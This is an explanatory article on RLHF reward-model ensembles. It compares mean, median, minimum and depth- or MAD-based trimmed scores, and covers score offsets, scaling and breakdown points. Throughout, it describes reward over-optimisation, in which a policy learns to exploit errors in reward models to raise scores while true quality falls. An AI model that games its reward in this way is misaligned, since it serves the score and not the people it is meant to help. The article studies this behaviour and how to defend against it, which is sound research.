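# Combining the scores of a reward model ensemble: median and depth trimming compared with taking the minimum

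## Why scores from several reward models are combined

A reward model is a neural network that scores the quality of a text, having learned from people's judgements about which of two texts is better. Companies that build chatbots use these scores to train them, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score is only an estimate, and a chatbot trained hard to earn high scores tends to drift towards responses that the reward model overrates. One defence is to score every response with several reward models and combine the results into one number. A single outlying score, high or low, has little effect on the median or on an average that drops the least central scores. Taking the minimum also protects against one reward model scoring a bad response too high, but it lets a single low score set the result, however far that score is from the rest.

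### From preference judgements to a score

The training data for a reward model are pairs. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. To get from marks to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and nearly all of them use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it step by step. Each item has a positive strength p, and a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), gives

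P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The formula allows for annotators who contradict themselves. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives it by assuming that a judge perceives each response's quality plus a random error and picks the response that comes out higher.

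The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number in place of the next word. Training adjusts its weights to make the following loss small on average over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If a reward model scores the preferred response in a pair 2 points above the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores that response 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on training. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it, which complicates later comparisons of scores across models.

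Reward models trained this way make frequent errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that its reward models agreed with 60–75% of the held-out labels. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), reward models trained on a summarisation task reached between 66% and 71%, depending on size. These were small models, and human annotators agree with one another only about 60–75% of the time, so perfect agreement was not achievable. Still, the next stage of training uses scores with this error rate as its objective.

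### Two ways to optimise against the score

The language model that produces the responses is called the policy. The simplest way to get higher-scoring output from it is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but shifts the distribution of outputs, and the shift grows with n.

Researchers measure that shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the new distribution's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. For best-of-n the standard formula is

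KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

in units called nats, because the logarithm is the natural one. It follows from ranks. Let u be the share of the original policy's responses that a given response beats. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected responses, and log u averages −1/n there. At n = 12,500, the largest value that Coste and colleagues could afford, the formula gives 8.4 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the expression is an upper bound and not an identity. It is close when the same response is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws. With only two equally likely outputs the true divergence never passes log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

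Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. An algorithm, in these experiments usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring ones become more probable. Left alone, it can carry the policy a very long way from where it began, so developers subtract a KL penalty and maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

Lambert describes this penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026. With the penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). Much of the trouble comes from this exponential, which magnifies errors in the reward. If β = 0.1 and the reward model overrates a response by 0.5, the error alone multiplies the response's weight by e⁵, or about 148. A larger β reduces this factor, but it equally reduces the reward for real improvements,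 because the penalty limits how far the policy moves regardless of whether the change is good or bad.

### Over-optimisation and how to measure it

Over-optimisation is optimisation that keeps raising the learned score while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Over-optimisation can happen even on new prompts, because the policy gets better at earning a score that no longer tracks what people want. It typically produces long, confident but unhelpful answers, or strings of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

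Tracking true quality with human judges is expensive, because detecting small differences takes a great many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimised a policy against a small model, that model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

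For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the form from runs with n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held at n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve and needed far more KL for the same improvement, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. In their setup, the KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same path but did not change the best gold score available at a given KL distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

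More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, drawing up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The peak gold score rose with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of log M only from 2.5 to 3.6, so overcoming over-optimisation through annotation alone would be expensive.

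The gold model is itself a learned network, so a flaw it shares with the small models will not show in the curves. Eisenstein and colleagues worried about this because their large evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the models under test. They added a second evaluator, a general language model that had not been trained on those data.

Gao and colleagues analyse the mildest case, in which the learned score equals true quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Under these assumptions, more optimisation never lowers expected true quality. The measured gold score fell rather than levelling off, so the errors that matter must include something more harmful than independent, normally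 distributed noise.

### Ensembles and where their members come from

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same response, and each model in it is a member. The benefit of combining their scores depends on members making different mistakes, and there is good evidence that they do once training starts to change the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, by pretraining five networks from scratch and fine-tuning each of them five times. On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. On less familiar data, two models with different pretraining picked a different winner from the same 16 responses more than half the time. The preference data had not determined how to score unfamiliar text, so the models learned to score it differently.

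Changing the random seed used in fine-tuning is a way to vary the members of an ensemble with little compute. Coste and colleagues built their five-member ensembles from the same starting network and the same data, but gave each member a different initial setting of the scoring layer and a different order of examples. Ensembles whose members share one frozen network and differ only in the scoring layer take even less compute. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the lightweight options. Changing the pretraining seed made members differ more in the experiment with 25 models, but it requires a full pretraining run for each member.

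Members can also learn from different data. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained two reward models on separate splits of their preference data, although they used one to train the policy and the other to check it. Coste and colleagues instead gave every member the full dataset, because they noted that training on a smaller share makes each model worse. Members can also come from different model families. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, assembled five evaluators from three families.

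An aggregation rule combines the members' scores into a single reward for the optimiser. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of members. The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted. The minimum is the lowest score.

The mean is the natural first choice, and it works well against ordinary noise. Averaging five members with independent errors of equal size cuts the variance of the noise to a fifth. In the example where half of the apparent gain was real, this raises the real share to five sixths. Averaging helps less when the members' errors are correlated. By a formula that Afrin and Shihab give, a correlation of 0.5 leaves 60% of the variance in place, and the real share is then only about 63%. A worse problem is that a single member with a large enough error can shift the mean by any amount.

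### Five members, three responses

A small example makes the difficulty concrete. The scores are invented, and they assume that all five members use the same scale.

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.32 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
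| C | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | −1.5 | 1.34 | 2.0 | −1.5 |

Response A is sound, and the members agree about it. Response B exploits an error in member 3. By the Bradley–Terry formula, member 3's scores imply a 99% chance that a judge would prefer B to A, while the other four members' scores imply between 27% and 31%. Yet B has the higher mean score, 1.32 to A's 1.00. If a policy raises member 3's score for B from 6 to 60, B's mean rises to 12.12, but its median and minimum don't change. Both the median and the minimum rank B below A, so a best-of-n choice between the two would correctly select A under either rule.

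The ensemble members disagree about response C. Four of them score it 1 point above A, which corresponds to a 73% chance that a judge would prefer C to A. Member 5 scores it 2.3 points below A, which corresponds to a 9% chance. C has the highest median of the three responses, 2.0, but also the lowest minimum, −1.5. The best of the three is therefore C by the median and A by the minimum.

The scores in the table are not enough to determine which choice is better. C may exploit a flaw that members 1 to 4 share and member 5 lacks, in which case taking the minimum blocks an exploit that the median lets through. Or C may be the best of the three responses, and taking the minimum rejects it because member 5 misjudged it. The five scores are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those scores can distinguish them. Choosing a rule therefore means guessing which case is more common among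 the responses an optimiser finds while searching for high scores, which are not a random sample.

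## Putting the members' scores on one scale

The five members' scores in the table were on a shared scale, but real reward models don't share one. The median and the minimum both depend on sorting the members' scores, so a member whose scores all run high or low for reasons unrelated to quality takes the same place in the order every time. Developers have to put the scores on one scale before they can meaningfully choose between the two rules.

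Adding a constant C(x) to every score for a prompt x does not change the training loss. The preference data therefore don't determine C(x), and its value depends on the same chance factors in training that make ensemble members differ. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that if C(x) differs between members, the median and the minimum are "meaningless". The usual argument for the minimum, made by Coste and colleagues, is that it prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. But "overestimate" only has a meaning if the member's scores and the true reward share a zero point.

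### Three members with different offsets

In the invented example below, response D is sound and response E exploits an error in member 2. The first two rows give the scores on a common scale. The last two rows add −10 to member 1's scores and +10 to member 3's, and leave member 2's unchanged.

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, common scale | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
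| E, common scale | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D, with offsets | −9.0 | 1.2 | 10.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −9.0 |
| E, with offsets | −9.8 | 3.0 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 3.0 | −9.8 |

On a common scale, the median ranks D above E. With the offsets, the median is always the score of member 2, the faulty member here, so it ranks E first. An average that drops the highest and lowest scores fails in the same way, because it always drops members 1 and 3. The minimum is always member 1's score. That happens to give the right answer here, but the other members' scores could not correct an error in member 1's. Each method depends on a single member in this way as long as the members' real disagreements are smaller than the 10-point gaps between their offsets.

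Offsets don't change how the mean ranks responses. They add the same constant to the mean score of every response to a prompt, so E's mean is 0.1 higher than D's with or without them. For the same reason, the offsets cancel out of the bound Afrin and Shihab prove on the quality lost when best-of-n sampling selects by the mean. They also cancel under a KL penalty, because adding a constant to every score multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor.

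The uncertainty-weighted rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, brings the problem back. The offsets above add a constant plus (20/3)(r₃ − r₁) to the variance across members, where r₁ and r₃ are the scores of members 1 and 3 on the common scale. The rule therefore penalises a response simply because member 3 scores it higher than member 1 does.

### A penalty during reward-model training

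Eisenstein and colleagues removed the freedom in C(x) by adding a term to the training loss:

η × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))².

They set η to 0.01. If a member scores a pair 5 and 3, the extra term adds 0.64 to the loss. Scores of 1 and −1 have the same difference but add nothing, so training pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero. The method needs no extra labels, but only developers who train their own reward models can use it.

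The penalty also fixes the zero point only on the training prompts. On a new prompt the network has to predict where the midpoint lies, and two members can predict differently. A smaller problem arises when the data rank three responses to one prompt, A above B above C. The scores in each pair can't sum to zero unless all three scores are equal, so the penalty works against the ranking, though only weakly at a weight of 0.01.

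Some reward models learn from labels on single responses, such as whether a summary is factually accurate. Their scores have no arbitrary additive constant, and Eisenstein and colleagues note that they need no adjustment.

### Unequal spread

Members that share a zero point can still differ in how widely their scores vary. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that different reward models had different scales. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), which combines reward models for filling in missing parts of images, treats inconsistent score distributions as a core difficulty. In practice, one network can be more confident than another about the same pairs, even though the Bradley–Terry formula in principle gives gaps between scores a fixed meaning.

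Suppose an ensemble has five members whose scores are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Four have a standard deviation of 1 and the fifth has a standard deviation of 3. If all five had the same standard deviation, each would supply the minimum 20% of the time and the median 20% of the time. Numerical integration shows that the fifth member instead supplies the minimum about 37% of the time and the median only 8% of the time.

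Real members' scores are correlated because they all partly track quality, and this changes which member sets the minimum. Suppose all five members score a response two of their own standard deviations above average. The wide member scores it 6 and the others score it 2, so the wide member does not affect the minimum. If one member instead had a standard deviation of 0.3, it would score the response 0.6 and set the minimum. Optimisation produces mostly high-scoring responses, so the member with the narrowest spread can set the reward for most of the responses the policy learns from.

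### Z-scores from held-out data

The standard remedy for unequal spread is the z-score. Afrin and Shihab subtract each member's mean score and divide by its standard deviation, computing both on calibration data kept separate from the search, training and final evaluation. Each member's scores then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the calibration data.

Subtracting each member's average score doesn't remove prompt offsets, as Afrin and Shihab note. Suppose member 1's scores run 3 points high on coding prompts and 3 points low on cooking prompts, and member 2's do the reverse. Over a calibration set with equal numbers of each, both members average 0, so subtracting the averages changes nothing. Member 2 still supplies nearly all the minima on coding prompts, and member 1 supplies nearly all those on cooking prompts.

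Global z-scores can create a difference in spread between members. The standard deviation over many prompts combines the variation among responses to one prompt with the variation in the prompt offset C(x). If responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and the offsets have a standard deviation of 3, the total is √10, or about 3.2. Dividing by it shrinks the gaps between responses to the same prompt to about a third of their size. A member with no prompt offsets keeps its gaps at full size, so the minimum on good responses tends to come from the member with offsets. Subtracting each member's average score on each prompt, and then computing one standard deviation per member from what remains, avoids this problem.

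### Statistics that follow the policy

Some developers compute the averages and standard deviations during training instead. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an ensemble from five different small networks whose scores were calibrated differently. They converted each member's scores to running z-scores before taking the mean, the minimum or the uncertainty-weighted score. Running z-scores are convenient and keep the members' recent scores comparable as the policy changes.

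The drawback is that the scale changes as the policy changes, and faster for some members than for others. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) reports that the rewards in its training runs differed in range, convergence speed and the level at which they saturated. Those were different kinds of reward, such as correct format and correct classification, so the scales of one ensemble's members may diverge less.

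The more serious risk is that a moving average can cancel the protection the minimum provides. Suppose the policy acquires a bad habit. Four members score responses with the habit 2 points higher, and the fifth, which lacks their flaw, scores them 5 points lower. Relative to the original averages, a response with the habit has a minimum of −5 and one without it has a minimum of 0, so the minimum discourages the habit. Once nearly every response shows the habit, the running averages have moved by +2 and −5. A response with the habit now scores about 0 with all five members, while one without it scores −2 with four of them. Its minimum is therefore −2, so taking the minimum now rewards the habit. This example ignores changes in standard deviation. The median favours the habit throughout, since most members share the flaw.

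Freezing the averages before optimisation starts avoids this reversal, but the members' spreads may no longer match on the unfamiliar responses that the policy later produces.

### Centring within a prompt

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. This would remove C(x), but GRPO does it after combining the rewards, which is too late for a median or a minimum. *GDPO* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead standardises each reward within the group before summing the rewards. Liu and colleagues designed the method for combining different rewards. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) adopted it for training an image generator, because the reward with the highest variance otherwise dominated the sum. Standardising each ensemble member's scores in this way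 before taking the median or minimum removes prompt offsets exactly and equalises the spreads.

Standardizing scores within each group introduces a new, smaller offset, because the average of 16 independent responses has a standard error of a quarter of a standard deviation. One very wrong score also inflates the group's standard deviation, which shrinks the member's scores for the other 15 responses to nearly the same value. The effect on the response with the wrong score is limited, because no z-score in a group of G responses can exceed √(G − 1), or about 3.9 for 16. The reversal described for running averages can also happen here whenever most of the group shares the habit.

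A fixed reference point avoids that last problem. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) needed one in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* because any non-linear function of the reward is sensitive to C(x). The median and minimum are sensitive to it for the same reason. For harmlessness, they subtracted the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the policy before reinforcement learning and subtracted an estimate of the 85th percentile of the scores.

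An ensemble can use the same method if every member scores the same reference responses. C(x) then cancels, and a score of 0 means "as good as the reference" for every member. Because the reference is fixed, a member that gives a new habit low scores continues to do so after the habit has spread. This assumes that the members score the reference correctly. A member that overrates a stock refusal by 1 point will score everything else 1 point too low, so a percentile over many responses is a safer reference than a single reply. Neither choice equalises the spreads of the members' scores, and the 64 extra responses per prompt add computation.

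### Common targets and ranks

Standardising with z-scores is enough only if a member's scale is just shifted and stretched. If the scale is also nonlinear, so that a gap of 1 means more at the bottom than at the top, Afrin and Shihab recommend learning a mapping from each member's scores to a common target. Their example is isotonic calibration, which fits the best non-decreasing function to held-out data. The target could be the probability that people prefer the response to a fixed reference, so that 0.7 means the same thing for every member. This requires labelled data, and prompt offsets must be removed first because the mapping's only input is the score. There is also no data to fit the function above the highest calibration score, and an optimiser will push scores into that region.

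Ranks remove offsets and spread together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called group ordinal policy optimisation, which replaces the rewards in a group with their ranks, on the ground that pairwise training makes only the order trustworthy. That goes a little far, since the loss does fit score gaps to choice probabilities, but gaps on unfamiliar text are much less reliable. For an ensemble, each member would rank the group and the rule would take the median or lowest rank of each response. (Combining whole rankings is a separate problem.)

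Converting scores to ranks discards the size of the differences between them. If a member gives 16 responses nearly equal scores, its ranks still run from 1 to 16, and the response it places last, almost at random, can have its minimum set by that rank. Afrin and Shihab warn that a rank transform alone doesn't justify adding scores across members. The same caution applies to taking the minimum, which treats third place with one member as equal to third place with another.

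### Counting who supplies the score

Whichever remedy developers use, they can check it by counting how often each member supplies the median and the minimum. They sample 16 responses from the starting policy for each of a few hundred held-out prompts and score them with every member. If five members share a scale and make errors of similar size, each should supply about 20% of the medians and 20% of the minima. A large offset makes one member supply nearly all the minima and another nearly all the medians. A member with too wide a spread supplies too many minima and too few medians. A spread that is too narrow is easiest to detect by repeating the count on only the highest-scoring responses.

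Counting each member's minima over all prompts can miss offsets that vary by topic. In the coding and cooking example, each of the two members supplies half of the minima overall, so the minima also have to be counted separately for each prompt. With five well-matched members, the member with the most minima on a prompt typically supplies five or six of the 16. If the same member supplies 15 or 16 on many prompts, offsets are the likely cause.

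The count of how often each member gives the lowest score should be made before optimisation begins, because it means something different afterwards. Suppose the members were balanced at the start and the scale was then fixed. If one member's share of the minima later rises, its low scores may reflect a fault in the new responses, and rescaling them to restore the balance would hide it.

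## Computing a median or depth-trimmed score

Once the members' scores share a scale, the simplest protection against an outlier is to sort them, drop some from each end and average the rest. Depth is a general statistical measure of how central a point is in a set, so outlying points have low depth. John Tukey introduced the original version, halfspace depth, in 1975 to rank data with several coordinates (She, Tang and Liu, 2021, *On Generalization and Computation of Tukey's Depth*). For single numbers, halfspace depth can be computed just by counting.

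### Depth for single numbers

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. On a number line, the two smallest half-spaces that contain a score x are the half-line running down from x and the half-line running up from it. The depth of x is the share of scores in whichever holds fewer, as Nagy, Mrkvička and Elías (2024), in *Which depth to use to construct functional boxplots?*, write it:

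depth(x) = min(share of scores ≤ x, share of scores ≥ x).

For response B, whose five scores include an error of 6.0 from member 3, the depths are as follows.

| Score | Share at or below | Share at or above | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1/5 | 5/5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 0.4 |
| 6.0 | 5/5 | 1/5 | 0.2 |

The deepest score, 0.2, is the median. As the scores increase, the share at or below each score rises and the share at or above it falls, so the smaller of the two shares is largest where they cross, in the middle. Nagy and colleagues note that the deepest value is a median for every distribution, with or without ties. Simplicial depth, a common alternative, doesn't guarantee this when single values have positive probability, as they always do in a set of five scores.

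Halfspace depth depends only on the order of the scores. If member 3's score for B rose from 6 to 60, its depth would still be 0.2. Shifting or stretching all five scores together wouldn't change their depths either.

### From depths to a reward

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Score the response with every member.
2. Put the scores on the common scale.
3. Compute the depth of each score among the scores for that response.
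4. Discard the scores whose depth is below a cut-off.
5. Average the rest.

The last three steps come from robust statistics. *Univariate and data-depth based multivariate control charts using trimmed mean* (2012) uses them in industrial quality control to average measurements whose depth exceeds a cutoff. Work on reward models has concentrated on other rules. Afrin and Shihab list the mean, the worst case and uncertainty weighting in their account of earlier ensembles. The figures below for responses A, B and C are therefore calculations on the invented scores, not results from training.

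With a cut-off of 0.4, the procedure discards 0.0 and 6.0 from B and averages 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which gives 0.2. This is an ordinary trimmed mean. When no scores tie, the i-th lowest of n scores has depth min(i, n + 1 − i)/n, so any cut-off removes equal numbers from the two ends. Zuo (2006), in *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth*, treats the two methods as equivalent. A cut-off of (m + 1)/n drops m scores at each end and leaves

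trimmed mean = (x₍m+1₎ + … + x₍n−m₎) / (n − 2m),

where x₍i₎ is the i-th lowest score. With m = 0 this is the mean. At the other extreme, as Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, point out, the largest possible m leaves only the median.

In the example, dropping the highest and lowest scores and averaging the rest gives the same result as the median for all three responses (1.0 for A, 0.2 for B and 2.0 for C). They match because the remaining scores happen to be evenly spaced. If member 4 had given B 0.9 instead of 0.3, the median would still be 0.2 but the trimmed mean would be 0.4.

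The procedure runs separately for each response, so it can discard different members for each. It drops members 3 and 5 for B but members 4 and 5 for C. Prompt offsets cancel when a developer compares two plain means, but they don't fully cancel between these trimmed means because each averages a different set of members.

### Trimming by distance from the median

Trimming by rank always removes scores from both ends, even when only one is wrong or none is. For response A it discards 0.8 and 1.2, although all five members agree closely. The alternative is to measure how far each score lies from the median and discard only the remote ones. The usual unit for this is the median absolute deviation (MAD):

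MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|.

For B, the median is 0.2 and the distances from it, in order, are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 5.8, so the MAD is 0.1. The score of 0.0 is 2 MADs from the median and the score of 6.0 is 58 MADs away. A cut-off of 3 MADs therefore removes only the 6.0, and the other four scores average 0.15. For C, the MAD is also 0.1. The cut-off removes only the score of −1.5, which is 35 MADs from the median, and the remaining scores average 2.05. For A, the cut-off removes nothing, so the result is the mean of all the scores, 1.0.

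*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) applies a cut-off of three MADs in this way and averages the remaining scores. Zuo and Zuo (2022) prove in *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression* that any cut-off of at least one MAD keeps a majority of the scores, because at least half of the distances are no larger than their median. An ensemble of five therefore always keeps at least three scores.

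Researchers also call this depth-based trimming. Zuo defines the projection depth of a score as 1/(1 + r), where r is its distance from the median in MADs, so a cut-off of 3 MADs corresponds to a projection depth of 1/4. Unlike halfspace depth, projection depth keeps falling as an outlier moves further out, and it is 1/59 for the score of 6.0.

The more familiar approach of flagging scores several standard deviations from the mean fails badly here. An outlier inflates the standard deviation, as it does with z-scores within a prompt, and *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) points out that it also pulls the mean towards itself. B's scores have a standard deviation of 2.62, so the 6.0 is only 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, which is the furthest any of five scores can be. A threshold of 2.5 standard deviations cannot flag any score until the ensemble has nine members, and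 a threshold of 3 needs eleven.

Many statisticians multiply the MAD by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation in large, normally distributed samples, while others leave it unscaled. In such samples, three scaled MADs are about three standard deviations, and three unscaled MADs are about two. Neither version is very reliable in small samples. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, simulated ten million samples at each size up to 100, found serious bias at the small sizes, and supplied factors to correct it. For three normally distributed scores, the scaled MAD is on average about a third too small.

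The method therefore works poorly for very small ensembles. Suppose three members' scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise of equal size. Two of the three often land close together by chance, which makes the MAD small and the third score look like an outlier. A cut-off of 3 unscaled MADs discards a good score 46% of the time, and scaling the MAD only reduces this to 33%.

### Weights in place of a cut-off

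A hard cut-off makes the reward change abruptly. Suppose member 3's score for B rises from 0.3. At 0.5 it lies exactly 3 MADs from the median and still counts, so the reward is 0.22. At 0.51 the rule discards it and the reward drops to 0.15. A higher score from one member has lowered the reward, which cannot happen when trimming by rank.

Weights that shrink with distance from the median remove the jump. *Robust and efficient estimation of high dimensional scatter and location* (2015) describes the Stahel–Donoho estimator, a weighted mean in which each point's weight depends on its distance r from the median, measured in MADs. One simple choice of weight is the square of the projection depth, 1/(1 + r)². On B, the median gets a weight of 1, the scores 0.1 and 0.3 get 0.25 each, 0.0 gets 0.11, and 6.0 gets 0.0003. The weighted mean is 0.19 on B and 2.01 on C.

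Smooth weights also make the theory easier. Cholaquidis, Fraiman and colleagues (2025) note in *Depth based trimmed means* that several earlier results on the estimator's behaviour in large samples replace the cut-off with a smooth weight. Even with smooth weights, a very high score can count for less than a moderately high one, so the reward can fall when a member's score rises, though it falls gradually instead of all at once. Rank trimming is the safer choice for a developer who wants to rule out such falls.

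### Even-sized ensembles, ties and a MAD of zero

An ensemble with an even number of members has no single middle score. If four members score a response 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 6.0, then 0.2, 0.3 and every number between them have a depth of 0.5. The convention is to average 0.2 and 0.3, which gives 0.25. Park and colleagues show that the median of 2k scores withstands only k − 1 wrong ones, so the median of four scores withstands one wrong score, the same as the median of three.

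The median is less useful when the members split evenly into two groups. The scores 0.0, 0.1, 5.0 and 5.1 have a median of 2.55, which is far from every member's score. Their median absolute deviation is 2.5, so trimming by distance removes nothing. A more cautious convention is to take the lower of the two middle scores, which is 0.1 here. An ensemble with an odd number of members has a single middle score, so this choice doesn't arise.

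Ties are rare among full-precision scores but common once developers round the scores or convert them to ranks. With the scores 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5, for example, each 3 has a depth of 0.6, the 4 has 0.4 and the 5 has 0.2. A depth cut-off of 0.4 discards only the 5 and gives a mean of 3.25, while dropping one score at each end gives 3.33. The two methods are no longer identical when scores are tied, so a developer should decide which one the code will follow. Sorting and dropping by position is simpler, and it makes no difference which of several tied scores is dropped.

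She and colleagues suggest counting each point exactly on the boundary as half a point, which is more convenient for their optimisation methods. In this example, that would give 3 and 4 the same depth, 0.3, and put the deepest value between them instead of at the median. The plain count works better for an ensemble.

The same five scores have a MAD of zero because more than half of them are identical. Dividing by zero makes the scaled distance of any other score infinite, so the rule returns 3 regardless of the remaining scores. *Robust measures of dispersion for circular data with an anomaly detection rule* (2026) calls this kind of failure implosion and distinguishes it from explosion, in which wrong values make the estimated spread arbitrarily large. Existing ties reduce the number of wrong scores needed to cause implosion. If two of five members already give the same score, a single wrong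 score equal to theirs reduces the MAD to zero.

Several methods avoid a MAD of zero when a majority of scores are identical. Zuo and Zuo set the MAD to 1 in that case, which keeps all five scores here and gives 3.6. This is sensible after z-scoring, where 1 is one standard deviation, but arbitrary on a raw scale. Zuo's earlier paper calculates the MAD from a higher position in the sorted distances. Averaging the third and fourth smallest distances gives a MAD of 0.5, so a cut-off of 3 removes the 5 and the result is 3.25. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, widen the interval around the median until it holds more than half of the scores, and the share it must hold grows with the size of the largest tie. In the example it must hold 80% of them, which gives a spread of 1 and a result of 3.6 again.

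A lower limit on the MAD is simpler than any of these and also handles near-ties. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.10 have a MAD of 0.01, so 1.10 is 8 MADs from the median and a cut-off of 3 discards it over a trivial difference. With a lower limit of 0.1 on the MAD, the rule would keep all five scores.

### Trimming only from the top

Optimisation favours outputs whose scores are too high, so a developer may want to discard only the highest scores. Oliveira and colleagues define a trimmed mean with separate numbers of scores to drop from the low and high ends. Setting the low-end number to zero drops only the highest scores, and the table shows the average for this case.

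| Response | None dropped | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| B | 1.32 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| C | 1.34 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.50 |

Trimming from the top moves the score from the mean, in the first column, to the minimum, in the last, whereas symmetric trimming moves it from the mean to the median. Dropping one score moves B to last place and puts C first. Member 5's −1.5 always stays in C's average and weighs more as other scores are dropped. A ranks first when two or more are dropped.

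Trimming by distance from the median can also be one-sided. Discarding only scores more than 3 MADs above the median gives 1.00 for A, 0.15 for B and 1.34 for C. This removes B's outlier and leaves A and C at their plain means.

### How many wrong scores each rule withstands

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of arbitrarily wrong scores that can move the combined score without limit. Davies and Gather credit the idea to Frank Hampel's work of 1968. One wrong score can move a mean without limit, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n. A trimmed mean that drops m scores at each end withstands m wrong scores but not m + 1, so its breakdown point is (m + 1)/n. The median fails only when at least half of the scores are wrong, so its breakdown point is ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

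Some authors define the breakdown point as the largest share of corrupted scores a rule withstands, instead of the smallest share that breaks it. Park and colleagues use this definition, which gives the median of three scores a breakdown point of 1/3 instead of 2/3. Under both definitions, the median's breakdown point approaches 1/2 as the ensemble grows.

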